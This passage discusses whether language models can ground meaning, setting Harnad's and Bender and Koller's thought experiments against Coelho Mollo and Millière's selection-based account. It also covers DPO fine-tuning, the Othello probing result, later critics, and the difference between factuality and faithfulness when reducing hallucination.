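Goldberg uses "grounding" to mean only a reliable link between words and a mechanism, whereas philosophers usually mean a link between words and the world. A commenter called MostAwesomeDude had the philosophical sense in mind when replying to the note, which Goldberg had posted under the name yoavg. The commenter argued that a system that handles symbols by their form alone cannot ground meaning. On this view, asking it for fewer fabrications is misguided, because no rearrangement of symbols can reveal which possible world is the real one.

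*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells the two best-known arguments behind this view. In 1990, Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each unknown word leads only to more unknown words. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways and learns the statistical patterns in their messages well enough to answer in place of either of them. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus's messages about coconuts have no meaning of their own, because it has never encountered a coconut.

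Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a model's internal states can be about the world if they meet two requirements. First, the states must carry information about the world, even indirectly. Text reflects the world its writers live in, and most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend entirely on what others have told them. Second, a selection process must have kept those states because they carried that information, much as evolution kept hearts because they pump blood.

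Preference fine-tuning bears on the second requirement. In next-word prediction, success depends on matching text. In a later version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank pairs of responses purely by factual accuracy, and a developer who runs DPO on the rankings. Success then depends on how the world is, so training favours internal states that track it. A state can have the function of tracking the world and sometimes fail, so on this account an occasional hallucination is a malfunction, not a sign that the model's words are meaningless. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that next-word prediction alone can have the same effect in limited domains. A model trained only on moves from the board game Othello came to represent the board, and altering that representation changed the moves it predicted.

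Harnad was not persuaded. In Skywritings' *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he grants that most words can get their meaning through other words, but estimates that around 1,000 can't. He thinks a system must be able to recognize and handle the things those words refer to, which would take a robot. He was commenting on the abstract of the first version and says he only skimmed the rest, so he was not answering the DPO example. Some later critics object to the appeal to selection. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, points out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour, and that a human judges the success in both cases. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, also considers the problem unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes a middle position, in which any reference in a language model derives from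 human practice, but the structures the model inherits can still affect what it writes.

The DPO example also assumes that training selects the states the judges intended. In the FLAME experiment, the preferred biographies were more accurate, but the trained model became less accurate, so training did not select a state that tracked the truth about those people. A developer can't infer from accurate labels that a model has acquired the right function. Whether it has is an experimental question, whichever theory of meaning is correct.

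### Which part of the dispute affects behaviour?

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a fully trained one exactly. On their view, the untrained model's states are not about anything, because no history of selection produced them. Yet the two models would give the same probabilities for every prompt, so they would obey "do not hallucinate" equally well. If this account of meaning is right, a model can be grounded in Goldberg's sense without being grounded in the philosophical sense.

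MostAwesomeDude's remark about possible worlds matters in practice because it identifies a limit on factuality that better grounding of the phrase "do not hallucinate" can't remove. Suppose the castaways always call a certain poisonous red berry safe. The octopus would repeat the mistake even if instructed not to hallucinate, because nothing in the messages distinguishes this falsehood from a fact. If someone who had tested the berry corrected the octopus, it would learn about that berry, but it would learn to avoid other falsehoods only if they shared some detectable feature.

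This limit does not apply to faithfulness. The octopus could check whether a reply contains anything that earlier messages did not, without knowing what a coconut is. It could also notice that a castaway has asked about a catapult, a word it has never intercepted, and hold back instead of improvising. Both tasks compare the system's output with text it has received or patterns it has stored, so neither requires contact with the objects themselves.
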